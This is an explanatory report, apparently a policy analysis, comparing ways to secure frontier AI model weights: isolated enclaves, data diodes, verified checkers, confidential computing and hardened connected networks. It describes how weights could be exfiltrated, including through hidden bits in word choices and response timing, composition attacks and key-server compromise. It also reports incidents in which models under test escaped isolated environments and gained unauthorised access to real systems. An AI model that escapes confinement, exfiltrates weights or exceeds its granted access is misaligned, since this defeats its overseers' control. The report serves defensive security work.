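Only software that staff have tested and signed can run in an enclave. To sign a program, someone with a secret key computes a signature from its exact contents. The accelerator checks the signature before it runs the program and refuses if even one character has changed. The rule also covers operators, the small programs that carry out single steps such as a multiplication.

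The draft bans interactive coding inside the enclave. AI researchers often type a few lines of code, look at the result and then decide what to type next. If this were allowed where the weights are kept, a researcher or an intruder with a stolen login could run any program there before anyone else had read it. The signing rule prevents an intruder with a login from running a program of their own.

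Approved programs can still do harm in combination. Suppose one operator copies a block of memory, another converts numbers to a different format and another writes numbers to a log. Each has a legitimate use, but a hijacked server could call them in an order that writes the weights to the log. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and write that current accelerators lack a mechanism to prevent it. Firmware could defend against it by accepting operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, engineers could merge many operators into one larger program and verify the whole, which requires no help from the chip maker but more work from the developer. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either method is practical for an enclave's work. Interpretability is probably the hardest case, because its researchers keep inventing new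 operations.

Thiergart and colleagues describe weight enclaves as "air-gapped subnetworks", but the same control lets code and queries cross the boundary over a network connection, so an enclave is at most near-air-gapped. An inspector who took the label literally would search for unauthorised cables and might pay too little attention to the permitted one.

The last safeguard on that connection is the outbound cap. The draft gives no number for it and leaves each operator to set it low enough that copying the weights would take unacceptably long, given the model's size and the attacker the operator expects. This works only if the weights are far larger than the answers researchers need, and the draft calls for other controls where they are not. Leaving out the number is reasonable in a standard for models of many sizes. But two companies could both follow version 0.1 with caps a thousand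 times apart, and an outside inspector could not tell from the standard whether the looser one was safe.

### The research network and its rooms

The wider research network holds the researchers' terminals, their code, the weaker models and the machines for most experiments. Its rules on software are looser than the enclave's, because research would become very slow if people had to review every trial program in full. Experiments written by a covered model run in confined environments, which are either separate computers or virtual machines (simulated computers inside a real one) with few privileges. A faulty or malicious program can do little damage as long as the confinement holds. Outside these environments, companies are to approve software in advance where they can, weighing security against speed.

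Confinement is also meant to restrain the model itself. Thiergart said that no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but that strong containment could keep a model from immediately copying itself out or taking over the data centre. According to the Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, the purpose is to buy time to develop technical alignment methods.

An outbound cap does little to protect research ideas, which Thiergart said may amount to only a couple of lines of code. Many researchers also need to know these ideas. The design protects them by giving the network no outside connection and by controlling who enters the rooms.

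Those rooms are called Red Zones. Every machine and terminal on the research network must be in one, including the terminals in a distant office. The construction rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which governs the rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell that muffles conversation and blocks stray radio signals. Red Zones have no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is outside locked containers.

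A Black Zone is an area with no network path to protected information. It can be in the same building as a Red Zone, even right beside it. Staff would use it for email, web searches and meetings with visitors. A researcher who wanted to check a newly published paper would walk out to the Black Zone or have a copy brought in through the staging area.

The access rules are hard for a working research team to follow. Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five sensitivity levels, with the highest for custodians of the weights. Only people at that level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Every terminal is in a Red Zone, so a researcher at level four would need a custodian nearby all day. A company would have to vet most of its researchers to the highest level or pay for escorts in every office. A later version could avoid this by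 setting a lower requirement for office Red Zones than for those that contain an enclave.

### One experiment from idea to result

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco thinks that a change in fine-tuning would help a covered model waste fewer steps on long programming tasks. Under the draft, the work might go like this:

1. She leaves her phone in the Black Zone, passes through the vestibule into the Red Zone and logs in at a wired terminal.
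2. She needs a public dataset. It arrives in the staging area, where software screens it for content meant to manipulate a model and a colleague reviews whatever the software has flagged. The approved data then enters the research network.
3. She describes her idea to the covered model. The request travels over an encrypted link to the data centre and crosses into the weight enclave.
4. The model reasons at length, then writes a plan and some code. Software inside the enclave removes the reasoning, and the plan and code leave through the outbound cap.
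5. The code enters a confined environment on the research network and tries the change on a small, lower-risk model. The results go back to her terminal.
6. They look promising, so she asks to repeat the test on the covered model. Her colleagues test and review the code, someone with the key signs it, and it crosses into the enclave.
7. The accelerators check the signature and fine-tune a copy of the covered model. Another signed program runs the programming tasks and reduces the outcome to a page of averages, which leaves through the outbound cap. The new weights stay inside.

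The work crosses the enclave's boundary four times, twice in each direction, and the researcher never handles the weights. If the page of averages contains something odd, she has to write another program, have it reviewed and wait for a second result, because she cannot inspect the model directly.

Review before signing is likely to be the slowest step. A model writing hundreds of experiments a day would produce more code than people could read, so the team would have to choose the few worth running on the covered model. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest sending out only a high-level plan and letting weaker models on the research network write the code. This would use less outbound capacity but may lose some of the stronger model's skill.

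Removing the model's reasoning from its answers can also hide signs that the model has misunderstood a task or is trying to cheat on it. To monitor the reasoning, staff would need to run the monitoring program inside the enclave and send out only its alerts.

### Construction and chips before the decision

The Task Force wants companies to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and able to activate it within six months of deciding to. It does not ask them to isolate their research today. The Institute for Security and Technology gives the activation goal as three to six months and warns that, on the present course, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI research has become automated.

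Activation can be that quick only if the slow work is already done. Chips are the clearest example, because an accelerator's security features are part of its circuits and a customer has to ask for them before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. The draft's list of these features includes a key store that the server cannot read, encryption on the links between accelerators, and protection against physical tampering. A company that asks after the chip is on sale will have to wait for a later generation. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want developers to negotiate with chip makers while the architecture is still undecided, and to test a sample of the delivered accelerators before accepting them.

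Shielded shells and filtered power supplies are also much easier to design into a new hall than to add around running machines. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that US data centre operators raised spending on physical assets by 40% between 2022 and 2024, and that the new sites are not on track to withstand advanced state attacks.

A company that prepares early pays for better rooms and chips now, but its researchers lose speed only if it activates the isolation. Nevo proposes a national programme with much the same aim, which would give the US government and industry the option of SL5 if it became strategically important.

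A patient opponent can exploit the years before a site is isolated. If the site runs for three years as an ordinary connected data centre and the operator then isolates it within six months, an implant from the first year is still inside, and isolation cannot undo the copying of research methods during those years. For the option to isolate to remain worthwhile, the operator would need to inspect hardware and control visitors from the first delivery.

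Thiergart and colleagues leave open several questions that builders need settled first. They have not decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and an architect cannot finish a floor plan without knowing. They are also unsure whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Their draft lets a company's own chief security officer certify its Red Zones, and they ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. An officer under pressure to open a site on schedule would have a conflict of interest.

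Some of this work has moved forward since March. The agenda for a July workshop on data centre security (NIST, 2026) includes a talk on AI705, the Task Force's adaptation of the ICD 705 building rules to AI data centres. According to MATS, the Task Force is also prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier laboratories, and its projects include measuring how productive researchers are behind an air gap. Those measurements would directly test whether people can do frontier research under these rules.

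## The case for a sealed facility that only runs finished models

The Task Force's weight enclave has to keep accepting new programs because researchers keep devising new experiments. A facility that only runs finished models hosts no experiments, so its designers can settle the software before it opens and leave out much of what they would otherwise have to guard. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes building such facilities to SL5. The facilities would answer questions using models that a developer had trained elsewhere, and protect the questions and answers as well as the weights.

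### Fewer features instead of more controls

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) presented the method behind this kind of design in March, five months before the report. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young adapted the method from System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which engineers first developed to prevent accidents.

Comer and Young started from the losses the owner cannot accept, such as a stolen model or a falsified answer, whereas security teams often list the attacks they expect and add a control against each one. They wrote down the steps a generic AI data centre takes to do its work and cut every step and feature it could do without. Then they defined how each remaining controller, meaning any person or machine that gives commands, had to behave. They repeated this cycle several times.

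To guard against model theft, for example, one rule might cap the number of bytes the outgoing gateway releases per hour, whatever the machines behind it request. The cap applies to any theft that has to pass through the gateway, including by methods nobody has thought of yet.

Comer and Young concluded that general-purpose machines with added controls have "limited upside". An ordinary server contains a lot of software that has nothing to do with answering questions, and most controls add more. This matters because, as Story and den Besten (2026) explain in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, firewalls and similar defences make attacks harder, but an attacker can combine several flaws to get around them or break into the defence itself. Leaving out unneeded features prevents attackers from exploiting them. Still, Comer and Young's conclusion is a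 judgement from a design exercise, not a measured result. Custom equipment also has few users who might find a flaw before an attacker does.

The exercise led to five choices:

- Service is intermittent, and users accept delays.
- The software is fixed, with no ordinary networking.
- The equipment is custom-built for this one purpose.
- Only a restricted set of physical goods may enter.
- As few people as possible work on site.

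Accepting delays is a security measure because it gives the operator time to check each answer. The operator can also stop the service when something looks wrong, which is hard for a company that has promised its customers constant availability.

Fixed software makes tampering easier to detect, because any difference from the approved version is a reason for alarm. It also makes composition attacks easier to prevent, because a finished model performs nearly the same sequence of operations for every question, and the hardware could block any other sequence.

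A small on-site staff gives an intelligence service fewer people to bribe but makes daily hardware failures harder to repair. The operator would probably install spare machines at the start, leave failed ones switched off and send in a repair crew on scheduled dates.

### How a data diode works

An ordinary fibre-optic link has two fibres, one for each direction. At each end, a laser sends light into one fibre and a sensor reads light from the other. A data diode keeps only one of the two fibres, so the receiving computer has no fibre on which to send data back. An administrator can also set a firewall to allow traffic in only one direction, but an intruder who takes over the firewall can change that setting.

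Commercial data diodes can cost more than $100,000. Story and den Besten built one for about $70 from a fibre splitter and two converters, which turn electrical network signals into light. The receiving converter still had a laser, so they covered it with electrical tape. The tape is good enough for an experiment, but an unsupervised visitor could peel it off in seconds. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) rates receivers with no transmitter as the strongest kind of one-way link, and ordinary connections that software keeps silent as the weakest.

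Ethernet devices negotiate their settings before they exchange data, and a sender that receives no light cannot complete the negotiation. The splitter returned part of the sender's light to the sender's own sensor, so the link came up.

### Sending data without a reply

Several later steps also need a reply. Before a computer can send data to another on its local network, it sends a request to find out which device has the destination address. Story and den Besten had to enter the answer by hand. Most web and file traffic then uses the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which begins with three messages: the sender requests a connection, the receiver accepts, and the sender confirms. The second message can't travel back across a diode, so TCP never sends the data. Even if it did, it would stop after the first batch because no acknowledgement would arrive.

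Software for diodes therefore uses a simpler protocol, UDP, which sends packets without waiting for a response. If a service needs replies, engineers can place a small program called a proxy on each side of the diode. The sending proxy supplies the replies the user's software needs and passes only the content across. The receiving proxy starts a new exchange with the destination.

UDP does nothing about lost packets. To measure how often packets are lost, Story and den Besten sent one gigabit of random data 10,000 times for each setting. In their baseline tests on Linux, 99.99% of losses occurred because the receiving program read packets too slowly and its buffer overflowed. netcat, a common tool with no protection against loss, failed in about 6% of transfers. Sending more slowly usually helped, but it made things worse with some settings.

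One remedy is forward error correction, which adds redundant data so the receiver can reconstruct what is missing. Suppose the sender adds a fourth packet to every three, choosing its bits so that each position has an even number of ones across the four packets. If one packet disappears, the receiver can reconstruct it from the other three, but it cannot recover two. Practical codes can repair more losses, but they also have a limit, and Story and den Besten found that losses came in clusters. With 2% of extra repair data, a program called lidi failed in 71 of 10,000 transfers. With 50%, none failed, and the average transfer took 1.61 seconds instead of 1.11.

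The other remedy is to send everything twice. Story and den Besten's program, pydiode, sends a block of 100 packets and then repeats the whole block, so a short cluster of losses is unlikely to hit both copies of the same packet. At the end it sends a digest, a short value computed from all the data, which lets the receiver detect any remaining error. At full speed, 0.38% of transfers failed when the data was sent once. Sending it twice took about twice as long, and none of 10,000 transfers failed, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.03%.

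Text makes all of this much easier. An 8-kilobyte answer is less than one ten-thousandth the size of one of these test transfers, so a site could send it ten times with almost no extra traffic. It could also use a slow line. *Grokya* (2016), a privacy design for connected devices, reports no errors in tests of a one-way link between two small computers at 115,200 bits per second. Such a line would carry the answer in under a second.

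For users of an inference site, an answer also serves as an acknowledgement that the question arrived, but it means that information has gone in both directions.

### One question in and one answer out

RAND's summary names data diodes and "formally verified cross-realm protocols" for moving data between the site's partitions. Suppose an emergency planner asks which roads would stay open if a river rose by two metres. Her terminal digitally signs the question. A checking computer outside the boundary confirms the signature, removes everything except plain text and sends the result through the inbound diode. On the far side, another program verifies the signature before any other software reads the message. This second check matters because a diode carries malicious data as readily as harmless data. Srinivasan and Vasu list several attacks that a one-way link lets in, including messages that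 crash the program reading them or make it run an attacker's code.

The model then writes its answer and passes it to an export checker. The checker confirms that the answer is plain text, pads it to a standard length and holds it until the next scheduled release. The outbound diode carries it to a server that the planner can reach.

As with the building controls, two opposed diodes make a two-way connection, so the site loses the guarantee that either diode would provide alone. Story and den Besten explain these guarantees with two older models of information flow. Under the Bell–LaPadula model, a system that lets nothing out keeps its secrets even if an attacker controls every machine inside. Under the Biba model, less trusted systems cannot corrupt a system that receives nothing from them. Because the site both receives questions and sends answers, neither guarantee applies to it as a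 whole.

The same difficulty limits an argument by Srinivasan and Vasu, who have filed for a patent on their design. They prove that an attacker on a distant network has no route into a terminal that only receives data, if the hardware is sound and the terminal checks signatures. In their design, the user reads the answer on a screen in the same room. A data centre that sends answers to distant users has the return path that their proof excludes.

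Separate paths for incoming and outgoing data still help. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, says in its security manual that diodes make it much harder for an attacker to use one path both to break in and to take data out. But the servers that run the model read incoming questions and write outgoing answers, so an attacker who controls them has access to both paths, and only the export checker could stop them from sending data out.

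*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) examines what an intruder could do from a compromised server. A language model often has several suitable words to choose from, and the server can hide data in those choices. If an answer has 100 places where either of two words would do equally well, it can carry 100 hidden bits and still read normally. A check of format and length alone would not catch this. Three such answers are enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key. A separate calculation is needed to find how low the outgoing data rate must be to make this method useless for stealing a whole model.

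The delay before an answer can carry data too. If an intruder can choose among 16 different delays, each answer reveals four more bits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway device to remove timing signals, along with data hidden in the headers that network equipment adds to packets. The device is meant for inspectors who verify what a computing cluster does, but a sealed site has the same problem. The site can remove most of the timing signal by releasing padded answers on a fixed schedule, because its users have agreed to wait.

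### What a proof about the checker covers

Governments call a controlled boundary of this kind a cross domain solution. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025) explains that these solutions can provide "controlled connectivity" to isolated networks, even across an air gap. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) warns against thinking of them as a single box that eliminates risk. RAND's plan is to make the most important parts small enough for formal verification.

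To verify a program or circuit formally, engineers write down exactly what it should do and prove mathematically that it does so for every possible input. A computer checks each step of the proof. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody tries, so it can miss an input that breaks the checker, and an opponent can spend years looking for one.

The standard secrecy property is noninterference, which means outsiders would see exactly the same thing whatever the secret was. An inference site cannot satisfy it, because its answers depend on the secret weights. *Formalization of security* (2026), a survey of machine-checked proofs, describes a variant called intransitive noninterference, which allows information to flow only through specified channels. For a sealed site, engineers would prove that nothing gets from the model's machines to the outbound diode except through the checker. They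 would then prove that the checker releases only messages in the permitted format and never exceeds the permitted rate.

Comparable proofs exist, including an information-flow proof for seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps programs apart. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that this proof took 27,756 lines for 8,830 lines of C code, and about 51 person-months. Those figures are too old to predict the effort needed today, but they show why a designer who wants proofs removes features first. lidi has only 3,592 lines of its own code but depends on 887,355 lines from other developers. A checker for short plain-text messages could be far smaller. Engineers can also generate one as a circuit directly from a formal description of the permitted messages, with no operating system underneath.

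A security proof holds only if its assumptions are true. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) points out that seL4's information-flow proofs "explicitly do not address timing channels". Programs that share a processor can affect each other's speed, and one program can use this to send information to another. A proof about a circuit design also assumes that the factory made the chip as designed and that nobody has bypassed it with a cable.

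More importantly, a proof about format cannot show that an answer is free of hidden data, because the 100 hidden bits fit the specification. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* therefore proposes comparing the answer with what the real model should have produced. A second machine runs the same model on the same question with the same random choices. Small numerical differences between runs sometimes cause two uncompromised machines to choose different words, so the method estimates which differences are plausible. An intruder can then hide data only within that narrow range.

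*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses the same threat with tests designed to stay reliable no matter how often the operator checks the results. This suits a site that must watch for slow leaks over many years.

This check requires a second machine that holds the weights, and its software would be far more complicated than a format checker and much harder to prove correct. A small verified gate could still release only the answers that the second machine has approved. Neither the gate nor the second machine would catch a message that the genuine model hid in its own answer, because the second machine would produce the same words.

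RAND says that operators can build these facilities today with proven technologies. That is clearly true of diodes, which nuclear plants and military networks already use. There is less evidence that it is true of verified checkers. *vCDS*, a 2021 paper by Daughety, Pendleton and other US Air Force and university researchers, found that existing cross domain products relied on software without formal proofs, and that outsiders could not obtain the products' specifications to check them. The researchers proposed a design based on seL4, which they believed to be the first of its kind.

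### Who could use such a site

RAND recommends secure inference data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. National security is the easiest fit, because agencies have relatively few users, already work in guarded rooms and often need to keep both their questions and the answers secret. Emergency response is a less obvious fit because the service is intermittent. It could suit flood planners, who can wait ten minutes for an answer, but not dispatchers handling ambulance calls.

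The obvious objection to a sealed site is that it cannot train models or adapt quickly. Training needs new data and frequently changing code. Even a finished model becomes outdated. If users find that it handles a new kind of question badly, engineers have to correct it elsewhere and bring in a replacement under the restricted delivery rules. Thiergart and colleagues argue that frontier development needs security standards that are "productivity-optimised and updateable", and a sealed inference site meets neither requirement.

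RAND responds largely by narrowing its claim to a few uses that can tolerate the restrictions, leaving training to other facilities. This helps explain why RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 but said two years later that operators can now build an SL5 facility, because running one fixed model is a much smaller job than developing new ones. But RAND also calls for detailed design and prototyping, so its claim is based on individual parts that work, and the whole facility has not yet been tested.

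Sealing the inference site also does not protect the copy of the weights at the training site. A thief will target whichever site is easier to enter. The sealed facility is therefore most useful when it holds something the training site does not, such as classified questions, or when falsified answers would do great damage. A developer mainly worried about theft of its next frontier model would still have to secure its training network.

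## The case for keeping the facility connected and hardening it

Developers earn money from most frontier models by serving the public, which a sealed inference site cannot do. The alternative is to keep the facility online and harden it by making each machine, account and program difficult to attack. Operators who take this approach accept that some intruders will get in, and rely on controls inside the network to stop them or catch them early.

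### Customers, patches and monitoring

A developer that sells access to a model has to keep a copy of the weights on machines that answer customers' questions within seconds. If its best model is also the one it sells, isolating the research copy does little to prevent theft, because a thief can try to steal the copy that serves customers. The developer then has to harden its connected machines whether or not it isolates the research copy. This argument is much weaker for models that a laboratory keeps for its own research and never offers to customers, which are the ones Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind.

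Another reason to stay connected is that the largest training runs may need more electricity or cooling than one site can supply, so companies link several sites. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects data centres in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model together almost in real time. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rule of one facility per weight enclave may make such training infeasible.

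Connected facilities can also install fixes sooner. According to Guo and Tomlinson, the average time between the publication of a software flaw and the first confirmed attack that uses it has fallen steeply since 2018. If a supplier publishes a fix on Monday morning, a connected operator could test it on a few machines that day and install it everywhere overnight, while an isolated site with weekly deliveries might wait until Friday. Most outsiders could not reach the isolated site's flawed software during the wait, so the delay mainly helps an intruder who is already inside. Designers who assume long-term surveillance have to expect such an intruder, so faster patching is still an advantage, though a smaller one than it would be if outsiders could easily reach the isolated site.

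A public model needs online monitoring in any case. Rivals who distil a model send questions that look ordinary individually, and the developer can see the pattern only by comparing many of them. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging users' questions and the model's answers, and using AI to screen questions before the model receives them.

Hardening is useful behind an air gap too. IAPS points out that attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. If every machine inside the boundary trusts every other, an intruder who gets in once can reach almost any of them.

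### Adapting existing standards

Operators of connected facilities can start from security standards that auditors already know. In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation compared several of these, including NIST's catalogue of security controls and ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It found the standards effective in the settings they were written for, and many of their controls carry over directly. But none was designed for AI training, so operators either treat their sites as ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls.

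The Foundation recommends starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and writing an overlay that changes only what does not fit. For example, one control requires operators to monitor traffic at the network's edge and at important points inside it. A training cluster may have no device between its accelerators that could do this. The overlay could instead require monitoring where the cluster connects to the rest of the site, along with stricter limits on the software that runs in the cluster.

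It also recommends that operators list weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets, and agree on names for attacks such as weight theft and checkpoint poisoning, with a separate response plan for each. At present, two companies could suffer the same sabotage and describe it so differently that neither would recognise the other's report.

The argument that staying connected makes standards easier to adapt is weakened by the fact that the same NIST catalogue can be adapted to prohibit outside connections. Thiergart and colleagues do this in their SL5 draft, which they wrote as an overlay on the catalogue. They mark the item on putting publicly accessible machines in a separate part of the network "not applicable" because their network has no such machines.

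In their draft for NIST, Guo and Tomlinson recommend a "zero trust" design, in which the network continuously checks every user, device and program, including those already inside. They want a person to approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service. They also recommend hardware that checks software before it runs, and confidential computing, which protects data while a program is using it. They mention that some operators may need a physical air gap to keep training data untainted. Their recommendations don't cover buildings, staff or suppliers, so a bribed technician could still steal a model from an operator who followed all of them.

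NIST took public comments on the draft from 27 July to 25 September 2026. The recommendations are voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley Rein expects them to influence contracts. The firm notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that some procurement rules already require federal contractors to follow NIST's main catalogue. NIST is also developing overlays of that catalogue for AI systems, according to the National Law Review.

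IAPS, which consulted 21 experts, proposes a standard that starts with current best practice and later adds protection against the most capable states. Companies could adopt the first stage in existing buildings and use it to show insurers and customers how well they protect their models. IAPS also gives a reason not to leave the later stages to the market: a company does not bear the full cost of a theft that harms national security or its competitors, so it is likely to spend too little on preventing one.

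### Anthropic's controls and the attackers they cover

Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4. Under these controls, two people must authorise access to the weights, staff computers run only approved programs, and changes to systems go through stricter procedures.

Anthropic also began to set preliminary limits on how much data could leave the systems that hold the weights. The limits worked largely as an alarm, because an unusually large transfer would stand out and security systems could block it. Anthropic expected to lower them until it would be very difficult to copy a model before someone noticed. Thiergart and colleagues want a hardware cap that holds even when nobody notices the theft. Anthropic also reported that setting the limits required its staff to find out what data was leaving and why, a benefit that does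 not depend on catching a thief.

These measures were part of AI Safety Level 3, a standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that is separate from RAND's SL3. In the 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic aimed for strong protection against most attempts by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees. The standard covered state hackers only if they used broad, untargeted methods, and it excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Anthropic therefore did not claim to stop the patient opponent described at the start. It wrote in its report on the new controls that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

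Anthropic (2026) published a third version of the policy in February. The old policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic now argues that some of the old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. A developer that accepted them alone might fall behind less careful rivals, which Anthropic thinks would be worse for safety.

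The same argument applies to isolation. If a strict air gap slows research, the first developer to adopt one may lose its lead to a company that protects its models less well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now also protects against insiders and names RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry. He objects that Anthropic should at least try to do what it thinks everyone should have to do. Anthropic's argument supports common rules, but until those exist it also gives every company a reason to wait.

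The recent assessments that placed Anthropic and OpenAI below RAND's Level 3 also raise doubts about how well existing controls work in practice.

### Confidential computing step by step

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but a server has to decrypt them before it can run the model. In principle, a computer can calculate with encrypted numbers directly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judges this too immature for models of this size. Confidential computing instead decrypts the weights inside a part of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that works roughly like this:

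1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the file. A separate key server holds the key, so someone who steals only the file cannot use it.
2. A machine starts the program that will run the model in a protected environment. The hardware computes digests of this program and the start-up software.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the digests, which proves what software is running. The statement also includes a new public key, whose private half stays in the protected environment.
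4. The key server checks the signature and compares the digests with those of the approved software. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the new public key and sends it over.
5. The protected environment recovers the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model. Ideally this all happens inside the accelerator, and the server's main processor only forwards encrypted data.
6. The environment encrypts each answer before it leaves.

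Confidential computing suits connected facilities because its designers assume that an attacker controls everything outside the protected environment, including the server's operating system and the network. An administrator with full access to the server could switch it off but not read the model's weights. If the protection were perfect, a developer could run its model on another company's machines without trusting that company's staff, and isolating the network would matter less.

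The key server then becomes an obvious target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over an administrator's account at a cloud company, finds the encrypted weights and edits the rules so that the key server will decrypt them. For SL4 and SL5, RAND wants the machine to create and keep the key inside the protected environment, where no administrator can release it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load especially dangerous models, which adds some isolation to a connected design.

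When the developer updates the approved program to fix a flaw, the key server must stop accepting the old version. Otherwise an attacker can run the old version, wait for it to pass the identity check and receive the key, and then exploit the flaw. The approved program can also leak the weights by accident, since it has to hold them unencrypted while it exchanges data with the outside.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic cover only the use of finished models. If a developer trains a model on ordinary machines and keeps an unencrypted backup there, a thief can take the backup and avoid the protected hardware.

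### Gaps in the hardware protection

Thiergart and colleagues report two gaps in current accelerators. One is that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor, even to check the code they run. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) confirms that NVIDIA's protection needs a matching feature in the main processor, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. A flaw in either chip could therefore expose the weights, and the developer has to trust the makers of both.

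Before releasing a key, the key server can check evidence from both the processor and the accelerator. *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, NVIDIA's design guide for operators, describes this arrangement. This evidence can reveal that someone has changed the software, but it would miss an undiscovered flaw in a chip that still passes every check.

These systems are hard for outsiders to examine. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, point to proprietary parts, undocumented functions and complicated exchanges between the processor and the accelerator. The security firm CENSUS tested cloud accelerators with confidential computing and found that the basic proof of which software is running worked as expected, but it could not independently verify the firmware that proof depends on. An intelligence service that had secretly obtained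 a manufacturer's signing key could exploit trust in that firmware for years.

The other gap is that chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to resist, according to Thiergart and colleagues. Data has to be unencrypted while the accelerator's computing cores work on it, so someone with the right equipment and enough time beside the machine may be able to read it. This is a serious weakness in a rented hall where other tenants' technicians come and go. RAND asks for protection against physical attack at SL4 and SL5, so confidential computing on current hardware cannot replace guarded rooms.

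The feature is still worth turning on because it makes many attacks through the server's software harder. Thiergart and colleagues require a stronger form of it behind their air gap.

### Traffic that nobody inspects

Hardening depends on detecting intruders inside the network, which is where existing standards fit AI clusters worst. Security teams usually place firewalls and monitoring devices between groups of machines, but the Foundation for American Innovation found that the networks between accelerators have no comparable inspection points. These networks are built for speed, and machines on them use remote direct memory access to write straight into each other's memory. The receiving computer's operating system does not handle the incoming data, so security software running there may never inspect it.

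Within a cluster, a link that carries 400 gigabits per second could copy the two-terabyte model from the earlier example to another machine in 40 seconds. Accelerators exchange huge amounts of data during training, so the copy might not look unusual. An operator can still watch storage and server logs, but a skilled intruder will try to alter them or avoid being recorded in them.

The Foundation also warns that stopping an attack may be expensive. If the security team disconnects part of a cluster because of a suspicious log entry, it may halt a training run that occupies thousands of accelerators. Managers will want strong evidence before they accept that loss, and a patient intruder can take care to leave only weak evidence. Controls at the site's outer boundary avoid much of this problem because interrupting traffic there need not stop training. An operator of a connected facility who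 follows this reasoning will close or limit many of the same connections as the operator of a near-air-gapped one.

### OpenAI's restricted network

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had got past the network restrictions of an environment it had considered highly isolated, and had compromised outside services (OpenAI, 2026). The incident matters for every restricted network because it showed that a capable attacker may get through a barrier that its owner has tested and trusts. A state service could direct similar models at a company's network and let them search for months.

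*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu, head of cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, as saying that air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore". He was talking about tests of models with strong hacking skills, which are much easier to isolate than a public service because they need no customers. Near-air-gapped sites also have permitted crossings that could contain unknown flaws, but they have fewer crossings than connected sites, and a data diode or a hardware cap gives an attacker less software to exploit.

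Restrictions can also fail through simple mistakes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a wrong setting in an outside company's test environment led to three Anthropic incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

OpenAI set out its response in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026). It is tightening access to model weights and moving untrusted programs into more isolated environments. It has added network controls meant to prevent a single compromised program or service from reaching the internet or another internal network. It also uses its own models to attack these barriers continuously in simulations. These commitments mainly concern OpenAI's own models, but many of the controls would also obstruct a human intruder.

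The incident partly supports the argument for monitoring. OpenAI found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached the best-known of the outside services. But the company had not been running its monitors on those tests. One team had seen warning signs in late May, and the managers who handled the first response in July did not understand them. An outside connection makes it easier to collect and compare warnings, but people still have to turn the monitoring on and pass the warnings to someone who can act.

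OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This rule addresses the reluctance to interrupt expensive work. But in 30 minutes, an unrestricted line carrying 10 gigabits per second could move 2.25 terabytes, slightly more than the two-terabyte model. To prevent theft, a rule like this needs either a much faster automatic shutdown, which OpenAI says it is working towards, or a line too slow to move much of the model in half an hour.

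OpenAI said the new safeguards had come at significant cost and delay to its frontier research, and in August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, was still on hold. The incident had not interrupted its products. Most of the tighter controls apply to research machines, and OpenAI had never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the breach. It could have isolated such a model more strictly without disconnecting any customers.

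## Whether a cap on outgoing data stops theft of the weights

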